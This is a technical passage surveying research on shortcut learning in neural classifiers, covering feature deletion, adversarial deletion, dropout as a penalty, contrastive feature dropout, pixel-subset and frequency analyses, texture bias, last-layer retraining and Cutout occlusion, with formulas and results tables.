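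The formula for exponential loss, e^(−m), shows why deletion spreads reliance. If feature d disappears with probability q_d, the expected loss is

L(w) = (1/N) Σₙ Π_d [q_d + (1 − q_d) e^(−yₙ w_d xₙd)].

Each feature contributes one factor to the product. When the feature supports the right answer, increasing its weight lowers that factor towards q_d but never below it. If x₁ is deleted half the time and x₂ is never deleted, the loss in the worked example is (½ + ½e^(−c₁)) e^(−c₂). However large c₁ becomes, x₁ can at best halve the loss, and any further reduction has to come from x₂. Cross-entropy has no such exact formula, so van der Maaten and his co-authors minimize an upper bound that has the same product inside a logarithm.

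They tested the method on handwritten digits with randomly deleted pixels. With half of the pixels missing, it improved linear classifiers' performance by 40% for squared error, 47% for exponential loss and 60% for cross-entropy. These gains apply when the developer knows roughly how many pixels will be missing, because they chose the settings separately for each deletion level, using validation images with the same share of pixels deleted.

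Deleting features during training also reduced classification error when nothing was missing at test time, by up to 22% on Amazon product reviews. The best deletion rates were 0.8 to 0.9, and the error rose steeply above 0.9. Van der Maaten and colleagues attribute the high rates to how few words in a review reveal the writer's opinion. Many of the other words correlate with the label only by chance, and heavy deletion makes the classifier less dependent on any of them.

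### Training against the worst deletion

Random deletion prepares a classifier for the average case. Globerson and Roweis instead assumed that an adversary deletes the K features whose loss would hurt most, choosing them separately for each example. Their classifier is linear and uses the hinge loss, [1 − m]₊, which is 1 − m for margins below 1 and zero above. The worst-case loss on one example is

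h(w) = max over α of [1 − y w·(x * (1 − α))]₊,

where α has a 1 for each of the K deleted features and a 0 for every other feature. The adversary's best choice is simple: delete the K features with the largest contributions y w_j x_j. If s is the sum of those contributions, then

h(w) = [1 − y w·x + s]₊,

and training minimizes ½‖w‖² + C Σ h(w), where C sets the balance between small weights and small losses. This is a convex quadratic problem, so a standard solver can find the best weights. The method requires a linear classifier, treats a deleted feature as a zero and needs a value for K.

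In the two-feature example with K = 1, the adversary always removes the larger contribution, so the remaining margin is the smaller of c₁ and c₂. Making one contribution larger would increase the weights without reducing the loss. The solution therefore has c₁ = c₂, whereas the smallest weights without an adversary give a ratio of 16 to 1. If x₁ is reversed so that it points to the wrong class, the two contributions cancel, and even a classifier trained against the worst deletion performs at chance.

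Globerson and Roweis first tested the method on artificial data with 20 features, one of them much more informative than the rest. As they deleted this feature from more of the test examples, an ordinary support vector machine's error rose, while the new classifier's error stayed roughly constant. They also trained classifiers to separate pairs of similar digits, using 50 images of each digit. The adversary deleted the most distinctive pixels, for example making a five look like a three. The resulting classifiers lost less accuracy than the support vector machine when up to 150 of the 784 pixels were missing.

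Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, objected to the penalty ½‖w‖² because it favours putting most of the weight on the feature that helps most in training. They limited the largest individual weight instead. In the worked example, the smallest limit that still allows a margin of 1 gives w₁ = w₂ = 1/5, and the ratio of the contributions falls from 16:1 to 4:1 before any feature is deleted. They also state that their method requires redundant features. The same requirement applies to hiding in general, because if nothing else in the input predicts the answer, hiding the strong feature leaves nothing to learn from.

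In the digit experiment of van der Maaten and colleagues, random deletion with cross-entropy did better than worst-case training at every deletion level. The test pixels were also deleted at random, which favours the method trained on random deletions. The result is therefore little evidence of how the two methods compare when a shift removes exactly the feature a classifier depends on.

### Dropout as a penalty on large contributions

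Dropout applied to the inputs is the same random deletion with rescaling. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, showed that for generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, its expected loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty. For logistic regression and dropping probability δ, the penalty is approximately

R(w) ≈ ½ · δ/(1 − δ) · Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ² wⱼ²,

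where pᵢ is the predicted probability for example i. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is largest when the model is undecided. The inner sum adds up the squared contributions of the features, whereas weight decay adds up the squared weights.

In the worked example, the inner sum is c₁² + c₂², which for a given total margin is smallest when c₁ = c₂. Weight decay penalizes w₁² + w₂² = c₁²/16 + c₂², which is smallest when c₁ = 16c₂. So dropout on the inputs removes the advantage x₁ had from its size. The exact penalty is also smallest when the contributions are equal, because it is convex and symmetric in c₁ and c₂. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) reports the same insensitivity to the scale of input features in networks with several layers, but warns that conclusions from approximate penalties can mislead even for a single layer.

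The penalty does not depend on the labels, so it encourages a model to spread its reliance across features without distinguishing shortcuts from features that will still work in use. It also does not always favour an even spread, because an input that is zero in most examples adds little to the penalty even when its weight is large. To test this, Wager and colleagues simulated 50 useful features, each active in 4% of examples, and 1,000 uninformative features that were always active. On test examples with at least one useful feature active, accuracy was 73% with dropout and 66% with a penalty on squared weights. Dropout favours rare features that combine with others to give confident predictions, which Wager and colleagues call "positively co-adapted". This fits poorly with the usual account of dropout as a way to prevent co-adaptation. It also means that dropout could strengthen reliance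 on a rare but predictive shortcut, such as a marker that appears in a few X-rays.

The approximation comes from expanding the loss around the prediction made without dropout. It is least accurate when predictions are very confident, which is also when starvation is strongest. For neural networks, *Information Geometry of Dropout Training* (2022) likewise finds that dropout acts as a penalty that depends on the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to the weights. However, the penalty is no longer a simple sum over input features when dropout removes hidden units.

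### Noise on the easiest feature

The same principle applies to networks trained without labels. In contrastive learning, the network is trained on two altered copies, or views, of each image. It learns to give views of the same image similar representations and views of different images dissimilar ones. A developer can later fit a simple classifier to these representations for a particular task. The usual advice is to choose alterations that preserve the information needed for that task. Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues argued in *Feature Dropout* (2022) that alterations which sometimes destroy this information can help, because they stop one easy feature from suppressing the others.

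Their theory uses a linear model with K features. Feature k is a direction μ_k, and the two views agree on it with correlation α_k. The network learns a vector θ_k for each feature, and the similarity between view u of image i and view v of image j is

zᵢⱼ = Σ_k (θ_k·u_k⁽ⁱ⁾)(θ_k·v_k⁽ʲ⁾).

A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities pᵢⱼ, and the loss for image i is −log pᵢᵢ. The network has learned feature k well if θ_k points along μ_k, in either direction. If the angle between them is φ, a classifier that needs this feature has an error rate of φ/π, so it does no better than chance at a right angle and makes no errors when the angle is zero.

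Adding noise to a feature s in one view lowers its correlation α_s. Tamkin and colleagues proved that for a small enough step, this makes the next step of gradient descent align every other feature k better, on average, than it would have without the noise. The theorem has three conditions, where C is a fixed constant:

- |θ_k·μ_k| ≤ (1 − α_s²)‖θ_k‖/C, so the network has not yet learned feature k well.
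- ‖θ_s‖³ ≤ |θ_s·μ_s|, so it has learned feature s to some extent.
- ‖θ_k‖² ≤ α_k(1 − α_s²)/C, so the weights for feature k are small.

This works much as it does in the two-feature example. The part of the gradient that aligns θ_k with μ_k is roughly proportional to the sum of 1 − pᵢᵢ, where 1 − pᵢᵢ is the probability given to wrong matches. Noise on s raises that probability.

The theorem covers only one training step. A simulation of a whole run used one weak feature, with a correlation of at most 0.5, and 50 dominant features with a correlation of 1. Adding noise to the dominant features after 50 of 150 steps made the network learn the weak feature faster, with little loss on the others. The effect was smaller when noise was added to fewer features or when there were fewer dominant features at the start. The theorem does not apply to this simulation, because its conditions cannot hold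 for a weak feature with nonzero weights when α_s = 1.

The experiments used photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with a second object pasted onto each. The object was a coloured shape, four copies of a handwritten digit or four copies of a letter. The experiments compared standard alterations chosen by experts, such as crops and colour changes, with those made by a viewmaker. This is a second network trained to make the matching task as hard as possible within a limit on the total change. The viewmaker often scribbled over the pasted object. When a single image was altered 1,200 times, a separate classifier's probability for the correct object fell into two clusters. The viewmaker thus tended either to hide the object or to leave it recognizable, much like a random mask.

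They then froze each network and fitted one classifier for the photograph and another for the object, testing both on unaltered images:

| Pasted object | Photograph, viewmaker | Photograph, expert | Object, viewmaker | Object, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 86.2% | – | – |
| Shape | 79.8% | 76.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Digit | 69.3% | 58.8% | 94.3% | 86.7% |
| Letter | 71.9% | 74.8% | 96.9% | 94.1% |

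The results for digits are the clearest support. Hiding the digits some of the time improved photograph recognition by 10.5 percentage points and digit recognition by 7.6. The results for letters were mixed, with photograph accuracy 2.9 points lower than under the expert alterations and letter accuracy 2.8 points higher. Even with the viewmaker, photographs were harder to recognize with an object on them than without one, so hiding reduced the suppression but did not eliminate it.

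The difference was larger in a test with sound recordings that combined a spoken digit with background noise from a café, machinery or traffic. The network trained with the viewmaker identified the digit with 60.8% accuracy and the background with 97.0%. Of two expert methods, the one that did better on speech reached 53.6% for the digit and 43.3% for the background. The viewmaker network still recognized digits much less accurately than a network trained on speech alone, which reached 92.4%.

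To check whether hiding the object was responsible, Tamkin and his co-authors prevented the viewmaker from changing the object or the pixels around it. Photograph accuracy fell from 79.8% to 26.0% with shapes, from 69.3% to 50.7% with digits and from 71.9% to 23.2% with letters. Accuracy on the objects changed little for shapes and digits, but dropped from 96.9% to 71.8% for letters. The direction of these changes agrees with their explanation, but the changes are probably larger because a viewmaker that cannot alter the object can make the task harder only by altering the photograph. The expert alterations do not target the object either, yet with letters they gave 74.8% on photographs, compared with 23.2% for the restricted viewmaker.

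All these accuracies measure what the networks learned, because each task had its own newly fitted classifier. They do not show which feature a single classifier would use if the photograph and the object both predicted the label.

### Why dropping units can leave a feature in place

Ordinary dropout would be an attractive remedy for over-reliance because it requires no knowledge of which features matter. The main evidence against it is a small experiment in *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al.), which trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two interlocking crescents of points, a standard test known as two moons. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary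 ran very close to some of the points.

The spectral decoupling penalty restored the curved boundary, but dropout, weight decay, batch normalization, longer training and a different optimizer did not. This result held on average over ten runs with different points and starting weights. Two moons is a toy problem with two inputs, so the result doesn't show that dropout always fails, but it does show that randomly removing units does not always make a network use a feature it has neglected.

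A theory of dropout in linear networks helps to explain why. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, studied a network with one hidden layer and output UVᵀx, where column vᵢ of V holds the weights into hidden unit i and column uᵢ of U the weights out of it. If dropout keeps each hidden unit with probability θ, the expected squared error is

f(U, V) = E‖y − UVᵀx‖² + λ Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖², with λ = (1 − θ)/θ.

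The product ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖ measures the influence of hidden unit i. At every global minimum, this product is provably the same for all hidden units, so no unit has more influence than another. The proof assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the target outputs are an exact linear function of the inputs, y = Mx.

Equal units do not imply equal features. At the minimum, the penalty becomes

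(λ/r) (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)²,

where r is the number of hidden units and σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of the separate input-output directions in UVᵀ, its singular values. Minimizing the total loss subtracts the same amount from every strength in M, and any direction weaker than that amount disappears.

Suppose M has two directions of strength 4 and 1, the network has two hidden units, and dropout removes each unit half the time. Then λ = 1 and dropout subtracts 4/3, which reduces the strong direction to 2.67 and the weak one to zero. Both hidden units are equally important because both carry the same strong feature. With 20 hidden units, dropout subtracts only 0.23, so the strengths become 3.77 and 0.77. The weak feature survives, but the ratio grows from 4 to about 4.9. In both cases, dropout makes the units redundant without making the network rely more evenly on the features.

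This calculation applies to linear networks with squared error, so it does not directly explain the two-moons result. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) extends the theory to deeper linear networks but leaves open how the penalty changes with nonlinear units or common classification losses.

A simpler calculation does not depend on the shape of the network. Suppose n hidden units each supply an equal share of a feature's contribution c to the margin. With dropping probability δ and the usual rescaling, the contribution has mean c and standard deviation

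c √(δ / ((1 − δ)n)).

In the ordinary training run of the worked example, x₁ contributed 6.22 to the margin at t = 44. If 100 units carried that contribution and dropout removed half of them, the contribution would typically vary by 0.62 in either direction. The average remaining error would rise from 0.0013 to about 0.0016, which adds almost no training signal for x₂. Removing x₁ itself in half of the steps would raise the average error to about 0.2, more than a hundred times the error with unit dropout.

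A mask therefore has to remove every carrier of a feature at once, in at least some training steps. Dropping a single input works in the two-feature example because x₁ has only one carrier. Dropping random pixels works less well when the feature is a background colour, because the remaining pixels still show it.

### What a local cover leaves visible

Covering part of an image removes a feature that lies entirely within the covered area, such as a logo or a single object, but not a cue that extends over the whole image. If dim lighting halves the brightness of a 32×32 picture, a 16×16 patch leaves 768 of the 1,024 pixels visible, all darker than usual. Covering 90% would still leave about 100 pixels, enough to estimate the overall brightness. A mask that large would probably remove most of the object, so it may weaken the object's features, which the network should learn, more than the brightness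 cue, which it should stop relying on.

Colour causes the same problem in contrastive learning. Tamkin and colleagues, who trained their networks with SimCLR, recall that its developers needed to change colours at random as well as crop the images. Even after cropping removed much of each picture, two crops of the same photograph had similar colours, so the network could match them by colour alone.

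Training can hide a global cue only by changing it across the whole image. Random changes of brightness or colour do this without covering anything, but they can also remove more than intended. Tamkin and colleagues point out that repeated brightness shifts eventually turn any image completely black or white, which leaves no feature that predicts the answer.

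## Experiments that reveal which features a network uses

Hiding a feature reduces over-reliance only if the network was relying on that feature, so researchers need to find out which features a network uses. They can build a dataset whose useful features they know, train a network on it and then change one feature at a time. This can show that the network ignores a feature that would have given the right answer, but only for features the researchers put there. They can also remove parts of the input to a network trained on natural photographs. The results then apply to the kind of network people use, but nobody has a complete list of the features in a photograph, and removing one usually disturbs others.

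### Slabs, digits and photographs

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built two-class datasets in which each example is a list of numbers, or features, and each feature predicts the example's class. A linear feature lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single threshold separates them. A slab feature's range is divided into bands, called slabs, that alternate between the classes, so a classifier needs four thresholds for five slabs and six for seven. In the main dataset, one feature was linear, the others had five slabs, and any one feature was enough to classify every example correctly.

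Researchers tested trained networks by replacing a feature's value in each test example with the value from another example drawn at random. They then measured AUC, which is how well the network's outputs rank one class above the other, with 1.0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. Scrambling the linear feature reduced AUC to 0.5, while scrambling all the slab features together left it at 1.0. The same happened with fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and with a wide network that received one linear feature and 249 slab features. When the training data lacked the linear feature, networks learned the slabs from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy.

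A network can use a feature even if scrambling that feature leaves its score unchanged. For example, suppose a classifier outputs 3f₁ + f₂, where both features equal the label, ±1. Scrambling f₁ reduces its accuracy to 50%, because f₁ always outweighs f₂, and scrambling f₂ leaves every answer right. But the classifier does use f₂, since its margin is 4 when the features agree and 2 when they conflict. Shah and his co-authors therefore compared the outputs as well as the scores. In the main dataset, scrambling the slabs left the distribution of outputs essentially identical, which rules out this kind of contribution from the slabs.

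In the image version, each input had a handwritten digit above a small photograph from CIFAR-10. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Scrambling the photographs had no effect on their outputs, although a network trained only on the photographs could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

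Networks can also rely on a simple feature when more accurate ones are available. In another dataset, the linear feature was uninformative for 10% of examples, so a network using it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy, while any one of the seven-slab features was enough for 100%. Fully connected networks reached 94% to 95% accuracy on test examples, and scrambling the linear feature reduced their accuracy to chance. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they had presumably memorized many of the examples for which the linear feature was uninformative. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change these results.

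Ordinary dropout failed here, as it had on the two-moons data. Combining several networks also failed, as did adversarial training, which uses training inputs with small disturbances chosen to cause errors. The joined images are an extreme case, however, because the digit always agreed with the label.

### Large features against reliable ones

Hermann and colleagues tested networks on data in which the more available feature was the less predictive one. Each example combined two features, spread over 100 input numbers, and they made one feature more available by multiplying it. When the enlarged feature was 64 times as large but predicted the correct label only 85% of the time, compared with 90% for the other feature, networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier did. Deeper networks relied on it more than shallow ones.

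Linear models showed little of this bias, unlike the earlier linear example, where a feature four times as large contributed 16 times as much. The results differ because the features in that example are never wrong, so the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and the faster-growing weight dominates. In Hermann et al.'s data, the classes overlap, so the loss has a minimum at finite weights. A linear model that trains long enough reaches that minimum whatever the scale of its inputs.

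They repeated the test with images of a circle and a square, in which each shape's colour was one feature. ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if the square's colour was the better predictor. They also varied the background in the bird photographs. Networks recognized more birds in the "wrong" habitat when the bird was larger or when the background had missing patches or no colour. Hiding only part of a background can therefore help, because the remaining part is a weaker feature.

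### Confident answers from a few pixels

For networks trained on natural images, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, measured how little of an image a classifier needs. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels S for which

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ,

where f_c is the probability the network gives to class c, x_S is the image with every pixel outside S replaced by the average value, and τ is a threshold such as 0.99. To find such a set, their algorithm repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least. It then keeps just enough of the last surviving pixels to pass the threshold.

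For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the average subset contained less than 5% of the image, or about 50 of 1,024 pixels. When Carter and colleagues kept only the most important 5% of pixels in every test image, a ResNet-18 classified the resulting images with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for full images. Four people shown 100 of these reduced images recognized 19.2% of them on average.

To check whether the network was simply overconfident on strange inputs, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only these 5% images. The new ResNet-18s reached 95.0% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way, compared with 51.3% for networks trained and tested on a random 5% of pixels. The group concluded that the surviving pixels contain real regularities of the dataset. However, the experiment doesn't exclude the possibility that the pixels' positions alone reveal the class, since the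 first network's predictions determined which pixels survived.

The sufficient subsets also differed between networks. A second ResNet-18, trained the same way from different starting weights and with nearly equal test accuracy, classified only 25.8% of the first one's subsets correctly.

On ImageNet, which contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the classifier Inception v3 needed on average 9% of the image to be 90% confident. These pixels clustered near the borders, although the objects are usually near the centre. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table, and for a giant panda they included bamboo. This shows that the bamboo can contribute to a confident answer, but not that the network depends on it. The panda's face might also have been enough, and the algorithm that selected the pixels could have discarded the face first. Testing for dependence would require removing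 the bamboo and leaving the panda.

The group tested two remedies. One was to average the outputs of several networks. Five ResNet-18s together reached 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and 77.0% on CIFAR-10-C, a version with noise, blur and other corruptions, compared with 95.2% and 75.1% for single networks. The other was input dropout, which set each pixel to zero with probability 0.2, both in training and at test:

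| Network | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, input dropout | Corrupted, ordinary | Corrupted, input dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.5% | 91.0% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.2% | 94.2% | 75.1% | 80.4% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 91.1% | 74.1% | 80.4% |

Both remedies enlarged the sufficient subsets, which Carter and colleagues took as a sign that the networks depended less on meaningless patterns. Subset size is an ambiguous measure, because a less confident network needs more pixels to pass the same confidence threshold even if it uses the same features. The gain of five to six percentage points on corrupted images is better evidence of a practical benefit, although some of that gain may arise because missing pixels resemble noise, one of the corruptions in the test.

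### Objects, surroundings and frequencies

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, looked for features that a person could name, which scattered pixels rarely form. They used the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network, whose units tend to respond to recognizable things, and selected the five units that contributed most to each of 232 ImageNet classes. Online workers saw the images that activated each unit most, with heat maps of the regions responsible, and judged whether the unit responded to the object itself, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 units, spread across 93 classes, responded to something other than the object itself.

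Singla and Feizi then used the heat maps as masks and added random noise z to the marked region:

x + σ(z * m).

A standard ResNet-50 was tested on images with noise (σ = 0.25) added to selected regions, which left the content recognizable to a person. Its accuracy on drakes was 95.4% without noise. Noise on surroundings such as water reduced it by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird, such as its head, reduced it by at most 4.6 points. Across all the classes, four standard classifiers lost about as much accuracy from noise on the surroundings as from noise on the object.

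The study calls a feature spurious if it often appears with the object but is not part of it. Such a feature is not necessarily a shortcut in the sense used here. For example, adding noise to nearby flowers reduced accuracy on butterflies by 21.5 points, but flowers will still be good evidence of a butterfly in most photographs.

Some features, such as the frequencies in an image, have no location. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) treated each image as a sum of waves, in which low frequencies describe gradual changes and high frequencies describe fine detail. A network trained on synthetic images first learned whichever class had the most distinctive frequencies, even when these were the highest ones. For photographs from ten ImageNet classes, the group removed one frequency at a time from the images of a class, ranked the frequencies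 by how much removing each one increased the loss, and kept only the top 5%.

When images kept only the zebra frequencies, a ResNet-18 still recognized 80% of zebras, compared with 96% in full images. It also labelled 11.8% of the other classes' images as zebras, up from 0.2%. The second result matters more because it shows that these frequencies push the network towards "zebra" even in pictures without one. The network also classified a person in zebra-striped clothes as a zebra with 99.8% confidence.

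Changing the training method or the network reduced the reliance on a few frequencies for some classes but increased it for others. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image, lowered the share of zebra images recognized by their top frequencies to 16%, but raised the share for container ships from 54% to 88%. A larger network, ResNet-50, relied less on the zebra frequencies but more on a small set of frequencies for airliners.

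Wang and colleagues also argue that such shortcuts can make a network appear to generalize. They tested the networks on paintings, toys and sculptures of related classes, treating "container ship" as the correct label for a fishing vessel and "zebra" for a horse. ResNet-18 scored 43% on fishing vessels, which share textures with container ships, and 3% on horses, which have a zebra's shape without the stripes. The fishing vessel result suggests that a new test set may contain the same shortcut. The horse result is weaker evidence, because not labeling a horse as a zebra isn't an obvious mistake.

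### Texture bias and its revision

In a well-known 2019 study, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely on shape or texture. They used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. The networks mostly answered according to the texture, whereas people mostly answered according to the shape.

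Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found several flaws in the test. The texture filled the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the image than the shape did, and it also carried colour and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. A forced choice also shows only which feature a network favours when two conflict, and the network might still rely heavily on the other feature in ordinary images.

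Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one feature at a time in 800 images from 16 categories. They cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape, and used a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. A smoothing filter reduced texture, and conversion to grey removed colour. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives accuracy as a share of the accuracy on unaltered images:

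| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| ViT trained on images and captions (CLIP) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

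Disrupting local shape hurt every observer's performance the most. Better training more than doubled ResNet-50's score in the local-shape column without changing its architecture, and CLIP scored close to people in all four columns. These results make it hard to argue that convolutional networks have a fixed preference for texture.

The evidence that networks depend mainly on local shape is weaker, because the treatments differ in strength. By the group's measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling a 6×6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. Comparing observers under the same treatment is therefore more reliable than comparing results across treatments. Shuffling also creates artificial edges, and some modern training methods, such as Cutout, expose networks to similar edges, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with them.

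The feature that networks relied on most also varied with the data. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, except for chest X-rays, which have none. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. A method that suppresses texture might therefore help a network classify photographs of animals but make it worse at classifying farmland.

### Learned but unused features

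When scrambling a feature leaves the output unchanged, the network may still have learned it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argued that this is common. They trained networks on bird photographs in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of images. They then tested the same networks on birds in both habitats and on birds against plain grey, and recorded the accuracy on the worst-performing group:

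| Training images with a matching background | Birds in both habitats | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any photographs of birds in the wrong habitat, and it misclassified most birds in the worst-affected group. Yet it recognized birds on a grey background almost as well as the network trained without the shortcut, so it had features for recognizing birds, but the background outweighed them. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, so they may have had those features before they were trained on the bird photographs.

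Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on joined images like those of Shah and colleagues. The upper half showed a zero or a one, and the lower half showed a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the upper digit always matched the label in training, accuracy on images with mismatched halves was 0%. They then fitted a new linear classifier to the networks' last hidden layer, using images in which the upper digit no longer predicted the label. This classifier identified the lower digits and the clothes with high accuracy. It identified cars and trucks with nearly the best achievable accuracy when the upper digit had contradicted the label in 1% or 5% of the networks' original training images, but not when it had always matched.

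That exception is the design Shah and colleagues used, so the two studies are compatible. A network can fail to learn a useful feature well if a much simpler one always predicts the label, but a small share of examples that contradict the simpler feature may be enough to make it learn both. Du's experiment with digits, cars and animals gave an intermediate result, because retraining the last layer recovered only part of the missing accuracy.

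### How masks and heat maps can mislead

Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new classifier because blacking out the upper digit was not a reliable test. A one has fewer white pixels than a zero, so a network may classify an empty upper half as a one. Its answer would then still be based on the upper half, and an experimenter who saw low accuracy could wrongly conclude that the network had learned nothing about the lower picture.

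If accuracy falls when a black patch covers the background, the cause may be the missing background or the unfamiliar patch. Any replacement absent from the training data creates this ambiguity. Singla and Feizi therefore used noise instead of black, but noise weakens the feature without removing it. Scrambling avoids blank areas but produces combinations absent from the training data, such as a zero above a truck. Ding and colleagues could redraw the robot's entire surroundings, which leaves a complete scene but requires a simulator. The problem is greatest when comparing training methods. A network trained with occlusion has been trained on patched images, so it may do better on patched test images without using more features on ordinary ones.

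Heat maps mark the region to which a unit or an output responds, but a region can contain several features. One of Singla and Feizi's maps covered both a cougar and some wires. They had to alter the image to increase the unit's activation before they could tell that it responded to the wires. Even a strong response does not prove that the feature affects the network's answer, because the next layer may give that unit a weight near zero. These problems also limit methods such as Saliency Guided Dropout, which use heat maps to decide what to hide.

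### Spurious features in individual neurons

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, used heat maps to locate shortcuts inside networks. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, they calculated the share of its heat map that fell on the shortcut and averaged it over N images:

s = (1/N) Σ (area of the map on the shortcut / total area of the map).

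The researchers mainly used photographs of skin lesions. Coloured patches appeared next to 47% of the benign lesions in the training set and none of the malignant ones. A ResNet-18 recognized 57% of malignant lesions without a patch, but only 37% when the researchers inserted one. Its neurons had scores from 0 to 0.8. Disconnecting those above 0.7 raised recognition of the lesions with inserted patches only from 37% to 40%, so the patch evidently also affected the classification through neurons that responded to other things.

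Retraining the last layer on balanced data, as Kirichenko and colleagues propose, raised accuracy on the worst group from 37% to 71% but barely changed the average neuron score, which went from 0.40 to 0.39. In an earlier paper, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), Le and colleagues had compared this kind of retraining to pruning neurons that encode the shortcut. Their newer scores suggest that retraining discards many neurons of all kinds and recombines the rest. They conclude that it improves the answers without removing the shortcut from the network. But the score doesn't account for how much weight the last layer gives each neuron, so it can't measure how far the patch still influences the output.

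If one neuron responds to both the patch and the lesion, switching it off removes useful information too. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) first tried to separate the two. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list in which few entries are active at once, then reconstructs the original activations from that list. The group found the 1% of entries that correlated most with the presence of the shortcut and set them to zero before the reconstruction, without changing the classifier's weights.

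With 25 labelled images from each group, the autoencoder raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on skin lesions from 33.5% to 74.9%. Last-layer retraining with the same images reduced it to 20.6%, and needed 200 images per group to reach 73.0%. But last-layer retraining did better for an AlexNet trained on the bird photographs, reaching 58.4% compared with the autoencoder's 41.2%. The test sets had only 100 images per group, so differences of a few points mean little, but these gaps are much larger. Accuracy stayed roughly level until more than 70% of the entries were zero. Ahsan and colleagues interpret this as a stable separation of shortcut and useful features, though it might also mean that most entries were redundant.

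### Choosing between reweighting and hiding

Retraining only the last layer is the faster remedy if the network has already learned the neglected feature. It takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even for large ImageNet classifiers, but it requires a small set of labelled images in which the shortcut doesn't predict the answer. If the network hasn't learned the feature, the developer has to add training images that contradict the shortcut or hide the shortcut in some of the existing images.

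A developer can retrain the last layer and then compare the network's accuracy with that of a network trained without the shortcut, as in the experiment with joined images. A small gap means that the network had learned the other features and only weighted them wrongly.

Hiding the shortcut is most likely to be necessary when it always works in training and the alternative is much harder to learn. This may be true of the robot that trained on a single tabletop.

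## Image classifiers trained with occlusion and tested on ordinary or occluded images

Covering parts of training photographs takes almost no extra computation and does not require knowing which features matter, so researchers have tried it on most standard image collections. They usually measured accuracy on ordinary photographs from the same source as the training images, but other studies used test photographs in which something blocks the view of the object. Both kinds of test provide evidence about how much of an image to cover and which part, but neither changes the lighting or the surroundings.

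### Five ways of covering

Five widely used methods fit the masking formula and differ mainly in how they choose the mask. The simplest is Cutout, which DeVries and Taylor (2017) described in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*. It centres a fixed-size square on a random pixel of each training image and sets everything inside the square to zero. The square may extend past the edge of the image, so a 16×16 square covers between 6% and 25% of a 32×32 image, with an average of 19%. DeVries and Taylor think the overhang helps because a network needs some training images that are largely visible. Keeping the square inside the image but applying it to only half of the training images worked about as well.

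DeVries and Taylor wanted networks to consider minor features as well, instead of relying on a few major ones. Their best networks with Cutout had error rates of 2.56% on CIFAR-10, 15.20% on CIFAR-100 and 1.30% on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Cutout reduced the error from 4.72% to 3.99%. The best size for the masked square varies with the data. The 2022 survey *Avoiding Overfitting* lists 16×16 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 8×8 for CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes instead of ten.

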